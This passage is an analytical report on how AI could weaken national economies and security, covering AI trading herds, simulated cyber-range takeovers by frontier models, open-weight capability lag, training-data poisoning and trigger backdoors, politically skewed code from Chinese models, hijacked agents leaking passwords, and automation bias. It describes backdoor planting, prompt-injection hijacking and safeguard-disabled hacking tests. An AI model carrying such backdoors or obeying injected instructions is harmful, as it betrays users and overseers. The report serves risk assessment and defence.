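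The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Hansen and Lee cite a different experiment that gives the general result some support. In it, language models traded an asset at close to its true value, making a price bubble less likely (Henning et al., 2025).

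Each participant in the experiment had a separate signal, but in a real crisis thousands of funds read the same news at the same moment. If they all asked the same model what to do, they might all sell without copying one another. This is an important way that AI could destabilise a market. Hansen and Lee distinguish it from herding and leave it to future research.

### Similar models in a crisis

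The economists Danielsson and Uthemann argued in 2024 that AI would probably make financial crises more intense. In Hansen and Lee's summary of the argument, AI can respond to a shock very quickly, and its widespread use could lead firms to model markets in similar ways. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) also warns of "faster, more vicious financial crises".

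A crisis of this kind might begin with a sudden fall in bond prices. Models trained on similar data now rate the same bonds as too risky, and bondholders sell. The price falls further, which leads the models to recommend more sales. If this takes minutes instead of days, bank managers and regulators have little time to intervene.

Similar trading rules have caused trouble before. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) gives the example of the US stock market crash of October 1987, when an automated strategy called portfolio insurance led to panic selling. The crash shows that the danger is real and doesn't require AI. AI would add to it by making trading faster or more similar than existing automated trading.

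*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, explains that a market can produce fairly accurate prices even if individual traders are poor judges, as long as their mistakes are independent. Traders who use the same model may all make the same mistake, which could make prices less accurate.

One reply is that funds will use different models, data and instructions, so some will buy while others sell. The collusion experiments partly support this. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues explained that their AI traders all used the same algorithm and settings, which helped them collude but wasn't strictly necessary. They also argued that no trader would want to adopt a better algorithm, because rivals would do the same and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems doubtful, because trading firms can't stop each other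 from upgrading, and the first to upgrade could profit before the others caught up.

Models from different companies may still behave alike if developers train them on much of the same text. Hansen and Lee cite research suggesting that language models tend to favour shares in large companies and to trade against the trend. A shared preference like this could push investors who use different products into the same assets.

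Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far or too fast. A halt gives people time to check whether a report is false and lets buyers raise money. It is most useful against a panic with no real cause. If the models still recommend selling when trading resumes, the halt will only have delayed the fall. Currencies and many bonds also trade directly between dealers, so no single exchange can halt all trading in them. The column on Naked Capitalism therefore proposes emergency lending that starts automatically, so that central banks can respond as quickly as the traders.

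These safeguards would probably shorten a crash that began with a mistake, but it is much less clear how well they would work against an attacker who planned around them.

### Could a state use AI to attack a financial system?

In June 2026, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, which describes how hostile states could use AI agents in campaigns that combine market manipulation, attacks on payment systems and false information. In its main example, attackers time a ransomware attack to coincide with bets against the shares of regional American banks. AI agents coordinate the ransom payments, launder the money and trade on the panic they helped to cause.

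Each part of this plan is plausible, since criminals already use ransomware, investors already bet against banks, and rumours can cause bank runs. It is less clear whether AI agents could combine these tactics well enough to reduce a country's output.

The simulations of collusion offer little support for the idea that AI traders could be used to attack a market. Their algorithms learned to profit by trading less on what they knew. This made prices respond too weakly to news, whereas an attacker trying to cause a crash would want prices to respond too strongly. Collusion also depends on the market staying open and other investors continuing to lose money, so anyone who wanted to destroy the market would have to give up those profits.

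AI agents attacking a real market would also get far less practice than the programs in Dou and colleagues' experiment, which traded millions of times under fixed rules. Defenders of a real market can suspend trading, cancel transactions or lend money to the target. A state could train its agents in a simulated market first, but it would have to predict how officials and frightened depositors would react.

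The scenario also depends on deceiving other traders, which the programs in that experiment couldn't do because they could choose only the size of their orders. The Atlantic Council claims that very small changes to data can fool trading models, even when the attacker doesn't know how the models work. If so, an attacker might be able to trigger bad trades. The damage would depend on how many firms used the same data and how soon they noticed.

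As evidence that such attacks have begun, the Atlantic Council reports that several Western financial institutions detected unusual trading in March 2025 that suggested someone had tampered with their data. It describes the details as confidential and does not name the institutions or say how much, if anything, they lost, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was an attack or whether AI played any part.

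The thefts the Atlantic Council describes are easier to check. It cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses from schemes that used AI, which the FBI considers an underestimate. Even if all of that were lost production, it would be only about 0.003 per cent of annual US output. The Council also cites more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency that hackers linked to North Korea stole in 2025, but does not show that AI made those thefts possible. North Korea relies on such money to pay for its weapons programmes, so it has an interest in keeping open the markets where it sells stolen assets.

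A government with no need to profit could accept large trading losses to cause a bank run during a war, when even a few days of confusion might be useful. To test this, researchers would need a simulation that rewards agents for damaging the target instead of making money. The simulation would also need banks that lend, companies that hire and officials who can intervene, to show whether a fall in prices led to a lasting fall in output.

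## Tests of AI systems attacking simulated networks

An attacker who wants to shut down a port or a power station through software first has to take control of computers inside it. Researchers can test whether an AI agent could do this by having it attack a simulated network. In early 2026, the best agents could complete a little over half of an attack on a simulated company. By December, two models had taken over a much better protected network in every attempt that ran to the end.

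### How a cyber range test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI planted a route through them. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the whole network.

A test has four stages:

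1. Researchers give an AI agent access to one part of the network and tell it what to achieve.
2. The agent works without human help until it succeeds or uses up its computing budget.
3. Researchers count how many of the attack's 32 steps it completed, from exploring the network to controlling all of it.
4. They repeat the test, usually ten times.

AISI gives each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The best models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have improved their scores.

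Developers normally add safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Testers often switch these off to find out what a model can do. The results of such tests therefore apply to an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards, or whose model never had any.

A slight improvement in an agent can greatly increase the number of attempts it completes. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each step 96 per cent of the time will finish about 27 per cent of its attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 98 per cent, it will finish about 52 per cent.

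### From half an attack to a full takeover

In March 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, published figures on AI's progress. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no headway in a simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps, more than half of the attack, for about £65 per attempt. No public model completed the whole attack. The models struggled to manage several processes at once, and their attacks were fairly easy to detect.

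In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The results are compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 per cent for the newer Mythos Preview and about 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5.

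AISI found a similar trend in shorter hacking tasks. It estimated how long each task would take a human expert, then worked out the longest tasks that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its previous estimate of every eight months. Over a year and a half, the tasks models could complete would become about 14 times longer at the faster rate and about five times longer at the slower one.

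Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

### A better protected network

The Last Ones shows what an agent can do to a company with poor security. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, to represent a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its design. The range has separate internal networks, and software watches each machine for signs of attack. AISI didn't deliberately include a route for an attacker to follow through the range.

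In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken through. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
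| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The two Astra models ran experiments on the network's defences and built some of their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is stronger evidence of capability than finding a route the testers had planted. It also weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's claim from earlier in the year that AI exploits existing gaps but doesn't yet create access to networks with sound security.

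However, the test doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside. A setup mistake let them reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company's network. AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and nobody was there to respond to an alarm.

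Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both statements are reasonable, since many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. AISI considers its results a minimum because a bigger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve them.

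The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reported a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, so success on Zero Energy doesn't mean that an agent can break into every system.

### What low costs change

A single attack on The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, which is close to the NCSC's £65. At an assumed $100 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000. The agent may need several attempts, so the better comparison is the cost of each success:

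Cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If each attempt cost $85 and 30 per cent succeeded, each success would cost about $283, or roughly a seventh of the expert's fee. An agent can also work at night, and an attacker can run hundreds of copies at once.

For attacks like this one, AI therefore mostly increases the number that can be carried out. A skilled person could already take over a network like The Last Ones, but few people have the skill and each can work on only a few targets at a time. An intelligence agency with plenty of money but few experts might gain a great deal from AI.

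Being able to repeat an attack cheaply helps less against a real network than on a range. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers can reset a range after each failure, but a real company may notice the first attempt and fix the weakness, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

### How soon weaker groups could catch up

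The most capable models have so far been closed, with their parameters kept private by their developers. A group that can't get past the developers' controls has to wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities. This gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the closed models. Publishing a comparable open-weight model ends the wait permanently, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

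In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag between open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

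Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. A full attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far as a closed model released seven months earlier, so its low price per attempt doesn't mean a successful attack would be as cheap.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July and later published its parameters. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. The table combines their results, from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with AISI's earlier results for The Last Ones.

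| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Completed attempts, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Leading American models (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |

How far Kimi K3 lags behind closed models depends on which ability is measured. It completed The Last Ones about three months after the first closed model did. Its average progress matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It was much further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

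The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match it between March and June 2027. Haigh also expects open-weight models with comparable hacking abilities during 2027. This assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps in capability, and AISI warned that past lags can't show whether they will.

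A small group would still need powerful computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each were compressed to half a byte. The group could rent the computers, but the rental company might notice what the group was doing. A government or a large criminal gang could get the computers much more easily. Attackers also don't always have to wait for an open-weight model, since intruders have already tricked a closed one into helping them.

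### AI for defence

The same abilities can help an organisation find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) tried this on published government software and described the results in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Over a month, teams at nine government organisations used AI models to find 407 weaknesses. One could have let an outsider run their own code on a system used to maintain an important digital service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

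The teams spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per weakness, not counting staff time. Some of the weaknesses were already known, or harmless because of other protections. The models also produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and each real weakness still had to go through the usual repair process.

AISI got similar results when it ran several models on a copy of its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. Defenders can also use AI to detect intruders and respond to them automatically. Open-weight models can help too. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used them to fend off an attack.

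Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can inspect their own software openly, and one repair can stop everyone who might have used the same flaw. But they have to make the repair before an attacker uses the flaw. Haigh advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't repair or monitor.

This is easier for a large bank than for a small water company, which may have old equipment it can't switch off and nobody free to check hundreds of AI findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, who thought organisational problems held back defensive AI more than technical ones did. Security staff already received too many alerts, and new tools were expensive to connect to existing systems and had to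 comply with regulations. The federation proposed technical help for US state and local governments, partly to avoid uneven security.

The British trial suggests that paying for the models is a smaller problem than finding people to make the repairs. A national team could search for weaknesses for many small utilities at a modest cost, but each utility would still need its own people to fix them. Without those people, AI could widen the gap between well-run organisations and the rest. One small utility serves too few people for its failure to cause a national loss, but hundreds of utilities with the same unrepaired equipment would be a much more serious weakness.

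### From a break-in to a power cut

AISI's Cooling Tower range, a simulated industrial site, is the most relevant to power and water because it focuses on operational technology. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it after getting stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the result showed little about how well it could attack industrial controls. In May, the newer version completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

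Cooling Tower has no defenders, and the agent starts with access to the network. The agent also faces no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real site, a single alarm might lead staff to disconnect the control system from the office network. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

The equipment would often be less familiar as well. A water company may use controllers from several manufacturers, some decades old and modified by its own engineers. In the NCSC's results, the models did much worse in parts of an attack for which they had little training data. An agent might need the site's own manuals and diagrams to work out what a controller does.

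Even an agent that controlled the equipment might be unable to damage it. Many plants have separate safety systems that shut a machine down if its pressure, speed or temperature becomes dangerous. An attacker could still cause a power cut by triggering a shutdown, but engineers can restart an undamaged machine much sooner than they can replace a wrecked one. Staff may also be able to run some equipment by hand.

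Range tests also don't measure how long a disruption would last. They end when the agent reaches its goal, before anyone tries to restore the system, so a completed attempt could represent a power cut of ten minutes or ten weeks.

An attack on a whole region would also require success at many sites. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, hackers damage 50 generators after months of preparation. If each attack reached one generator and succeeded three times in ten, as on Cooling Tower, they would need about 170 attacks. AI could make that many attempts affordable. But the attackers would also have to stay hidden in dozens of networks until they were ready to strike, and their failed attempts would give other power companies reason to look for them.

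## Experiments on corrupted AI models and over-reliance on AI

An AI system can do damage while it appears to work normally. Someone may have corrupted it so that it fails only in certain situations, or its users may trust it so much that they stop noticing its mistakes. Researchers have observed both problems, but the effects they measured were gibberish, flawed computer code and careless supervision. The claim that these failures would reduce economic output or military strength is still supported mostly by argument.

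### How a few documents can corrupt a model

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, where an attacker could plant documents. In one kind of data poisoning, the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor. Ordinary tests probably won't reveal it, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

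Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, this would mean planting 260 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

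Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but this did not dilute the effect, so they were no safer than the small ones.

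Gibberish is easy to measure, but users would notice it quickly, so an attacker who wanted to weaken an economy would probably prefer plausible mistakes. In its own account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safeguards. The models in the study were also small by current standards. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that AISI and CAISI tested in 2026, has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

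The experiment also left out the later training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that a backdoor can survive ordinary later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, mainly when the planted text makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. That was about 100 million tokens in their experiments, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who tested only general ability would have found nothing wrong.

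An attacker also has to get the text into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text developers take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one widely used dataset. Many other websites let outsiders post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how much text planted this way survives when developers collect and filter web pages.

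Anthropic thinks getting this access is harder for attackers than writing enough documents. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the text before the developer inspects the data and tests the model. A ministry or bank that buys the finished model usually lacks this advantage because it can't see the data the model was trained on.

### Do Chinese models write worse code for American users?

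A government with power over an AI developer could corrupt a model without planting anything on the web, because the developer controls the training. American companies use Chinese models to write software because the models are cheap. Several groups have tested whether these models work worse for some customers than for others.

The American security company CrowdStrike ran the best-documented test, described in its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, 50 programming tasks, then repeated them with 120 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Taiwan or a company run by Uyghurs. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each request five times and had another AI model grade the code for security.

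In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Booz Allen's requests appeared to come from different users, including developers working for the US government. The Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the results of a third test, in which the AI security company Hirundo looked at applications that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote for American and Chinese defence contractors.

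In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) gave six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and another Qwen model, coding tasks that left politics out. The tasks covered eight kinds of critical infrastructure, among them energy, defence and nuclear power.

| Test | Model | Change in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | No customer named → industrial control system in Tibet | Seriously flawed code rose from 19% to 27.2% |
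| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | Neutral user → US government user | About 130% more flaws |
| Booz Allen | Kimi K2.5 | Neutral user → US government user | Similar quality |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | Chinese → American defence contractor | Flawed applications rose from 59% to 70% |
| Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran | Six models | No context → infrastructure sector | Flagged code fell from 14.0% to 11.4%, a gap that could be chance |

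Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. CrowdStrike sent 250 requests for each description, so the Tibet result is a rise from about 48 flawed programs to 68. With 120 descriptions, a few would show large gaps by chance alone. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern, because the company found significantly worse code for several groups that Beijing considers sensitive, including Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement.

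Booz Allen's sample was thinner. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 for flaws. That would be about 41 scored runs per combination if they were spread evenly over five models and five types of user. The effect also varied greatly between models. Fox News reports increases of 20 per cent for MiniMax and 5 per cent for DeepSeek, compared with Qwen's 130 per cent.

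Changing the customer can also change the task. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran rewrote nine tasks in the language of a particular industry, six ended up with different inputs or requirements. If a model writes a more elaborate program for a government agency than for an unnamed user, it has more chances to make mistakes.

The experiments don't show sabotage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, titled its summary of the CrowdStrike research *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), but CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to do this. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the model had come to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general. Booz Allen also did not claim that anyone had inserted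 the flaws on purpose. Its results would be odd if China had a national policy of sabotage, since Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models tested, below Claude.

An accidental weakness can still help an attacker, but it may be easier to remove. In Hirundo's test, the gap between American and Chinese customers disappeared after a change to the model's parameters. Anyone who knows what to look for can make such changes to an open-weight model.

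AI models often write insecure code even when nobody has tampered with them. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports on tests of 18 models by Veracode, a company that sells security scanning. The code contained a flaw in 38 per cent of cases, and even the two best models failed more than a quarter of the tasks. An enemy would therefore already have plenty of weak software to attack, but a planted flaw would be more useful because the enemy would know in advance where it was and how to use it.

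### Slanted answers and hijacked agents

It is easier to show that Chinese models give slanted answers on politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) found that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims as American models did.

A model's answers can depend on who runs it and what language the user writes in. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 sensitive questions about China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but its answers to similar questions about the United States did not. When a copy of the model ran on Amazon's servers, its answers did not differ on either set of questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) identifies six models that answered political questions factually in English but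 refused or steered the answer in Chinese. A government that tested a model only in English could miss this behavior.

These tests of political answers, such as accounts of the Tiananmen Square protests, can't establish whether the bias extends to practical advice, such as how to supply an army near Taiwan. Bias in practical advice would be more dangerous because it could disrupt military operations, for example by causing spare parts to be sent to the wrong base.

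For AI agents, poor protection against outsiders may matter more than political bias. NIST found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In NIST's simulation, hijacked agents ran malware and sent out users' passwords. Anyone who can get such an agent to read their text could exploit this weakness, with or without ties to China.

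### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Bad advice does little harm if someone notices and corrects it. Automation bias makes people less likely to do so, and they may also overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, cites a 2012 review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the armed forces. The review found that people supervise less carefully once an automated system has given them an answer. It is good evidence of this tendency in several professions, but it predates modern language models. These models can explain a wrong answer fluently, which may make it more convincing, but they can also answer follow-up questions, which may help a careful user find the mistake.

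An organisation can suffer from automation bias and still do better with AI than without it. In a hypothetical army supply office that handles 1,000 orders a day, officers working alone get 100 wrong. An AI system gets only 50 wrong, and officers who check its work carefully catch 40 of those, so ten mistakes get through. After a year of mostly good advice, the officers become careless and catch only ten, so 40 mistakes get through. That is four times as many as before, but still fewer than when the officers worked alone.

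Average accuracy can hide sabotage. Forty mistakes scattered across an army's orders would be a nuisance, but if someone has poisoned the AI system so that all 40 affect the parts for one type of helicopter, those helicopters may soon be unable to fly. The office placing the orders would still look more accurate than it did before it had AI. An inspector would need to examine errors by type of equipment, instead of counting them all together, to find the problem.

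Pressure to adopt AI quickly could leave less time for such checks. In a January 2026 memorandum that ARI quotes, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This judgement may be reasonable if a rival is gaining an advantage from AI, but accepting imperfect alignment makes it more important to know how often officers overrule the system and how often they are right to do so.

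### Losing the ability to work without AI

Even perfectly reliable AI can create a weakness if people can no longer do the work themselves. Skilled workers may get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn. The second problem is harder to reverse, because retired experts can't retrain a whole profession during an emergency.

To measure skill loss, researchers need to test people without AI, both before and after they start using it, because a test of how well people work with AI would not detect the loss. They also need a comparison group that never used AI, since performance can fall for other reasons, such as a heavier workload.

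A rough calculation shows how much lost skill could lengthen a disruption. Suppose a customs service clears 1,000 containers a day with AI, then loses the AI for ten days because of a fault or because the supplier withdraws it. When the AI returns, the service can clear up to 1,200 a day.

| Containers cleared by hand each day | Backlog after ten days | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3,000 | 15 days |
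| 200 | 8,000 | 40 days |

The fault is the same in both cases, but the disruption lasts much longer when skills and staff have been lost. This loss also makes the AI harder to switch off. Managers who suspect an error might keep using the system because stopping it would certainly cause an immediate backlog, while the error might be minor.

### Gradual disempowerment

A broader argument, called gradual disempowerment, is that replacing human work with AI could slowly weaken people's control over economies and states, even if no system fails and nobody attacks. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have practical reasons to consider what people want. These reasons weaken as AI does more of the work.

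Each step can make sense to the people who take it. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry lets AI draft rules because that is faster. Officials find it harder to judge the drafts because fewer of them have written rules themselves. The changes can also reinforce each other. If a few companies with little need for workers come to provide most of a government's revenue, the government may pay more attention to those companies than to its voters.

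One objection is that people's influence doesn't depend only on their work. Pensioners have considerable political power in many democracies, although most no longer have jobs. Voting rights, property and courts could protect other people too, and governments can require human approval for important decisions. Supporters of the argument can reply that these protections partly depend on people's ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders, and that human approval offers little protection if nobody understands the decision.

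It is also unclear whether this process would reduce national capacity. Output could grow throughout, and an army with more AI might be stronger. Citizens would lose control over how the state used its capacity, which is a serious harm but a different one. Capacity would fall only if the systems served the country's needs badly, or if they failed and nobody could take over their work.

The argument rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a possible comparison, but political scientists disagree about how much the oil itself weakens citizens' influence. Norway has a lot of oil and a strong democracy, which suggests that institutions established before the oil was found can make a large difference.

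### From a bad answer to a national loss

A corrupted or over-trusted model would have to be widely used before its mistakes could affect a whole country. AI already writes a large part of new software. ARI cites a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of professional developers used AI tools every day. NIST has warned of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many systems depend on the same model and fail in the same way.

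One corrupted tool could reach many users. According to ARI, in July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant with 964,000 installations, and Amazon distributed them in the official version. Only a programming error in the instructions kept them from running. The attacker tampered with the software around the model, which did not require data poisoning.

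The error would also have to go unnoticed long enough to do harm. Booz Allen found that its flawed programs passed an ordinary code review but failed security testing, so whether an error is caught depends on which checks an organisation uses. Automatic scanners aren't enough, because they can miss flaws. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran took 90 programs from categories in which two scanners had found no flaws, examined them by hand, and judged 24 to be vulnerable.

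In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Captain Scott Pleasants of the US Army Reserve describes how a poisoned AI inspection system might approve defective parts for months or years, gradually making military equipment less reliable. He gives no example of this happening. His main comparison is with Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid, in which hackers took control of existing equipment instead of corrupting a model's training. Mechanics would notice if new parts kept breaking, although they might not suspect the inspection software. An attacker could avoid this by using a backdoor whose trigger appears only in wartime, but the backdoor would have to survive every update until the war began.

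Finally, staff would have to lack a good alternative when the error was discovered. If they can return to manual work or switch to another developer's model, the loss may last only a few days, although even that could be too long in a war. A second model is less useful as a backup if it was trained on the same poisoned text.

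## Measured losses from market shocks and infrastructure failures

Past market crashes and infrastructure failures give a baseline for how much damage each channel does and how quickly countries recover. AI played no proven part in any of the cases below. Some stopped work for days or weeks, but most cost well under 0.1 per cent of annual national output.

### Why prices recover from false news

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a real order, not a false report. A joint report by the two US market regulators found that a fund company had set a computer to sell $4.1 billion of share futures without regard to price or time. Automated traders bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. Trading in the contract paused for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices had recovered about twenty minutes later. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades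 made at absurd prices. The main lasting effect was a set of circuit breakers for individual shares. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day, but his orders alone are unlikely to have caused the crash.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 index of US shares fell by almost 1 per cent, a paper loss that Reuters put at $136 billion. The index recovered within about five minutes.

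On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused the S&P 500 to fall by about 0.3 per cent. The index recovered within minutes, after the local fire department denied the report. The picture looked AI-generated, although nobody has established who made it. Someone could have made a similar picture with ordinary photo-editing software, so AI contributed little, if anything, to the fall.

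The largest swing came from a false claim that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on new US tariffs. Social media accounts spread the claim on 7 April 2025, while markets were falling because of the tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4 per cent to a gain of more than 3 per cent. The White House denied the story, the gain vanished within minutes, and the index ended the day 0.2 per cent lower. Two days later Trump announced a real pause and shares rose by 9.5 per cent.

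The tariff post was only a line of text, but it moved the market more than twenty times as much as the Pentagon picture. Investors had been waiting for exactly that news. Timing may therefore matter more in market manipulation than how realistic the fake is, and AI helps most with realism.

These prices recovered because the false reports did not change what the companies were worth. If a false report pushes a share's price down, anyone who learns the truth can buy cheaply and gain when other investors learn it too, and their buying brings the price back up. Recovery takes longer if nobody can check the report, or if the investors who would normally buy have run out of money. Some investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell before the price recovers. Their losses are permanent, but the buyers gain the same amount.

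### Why a bank run may not reverse

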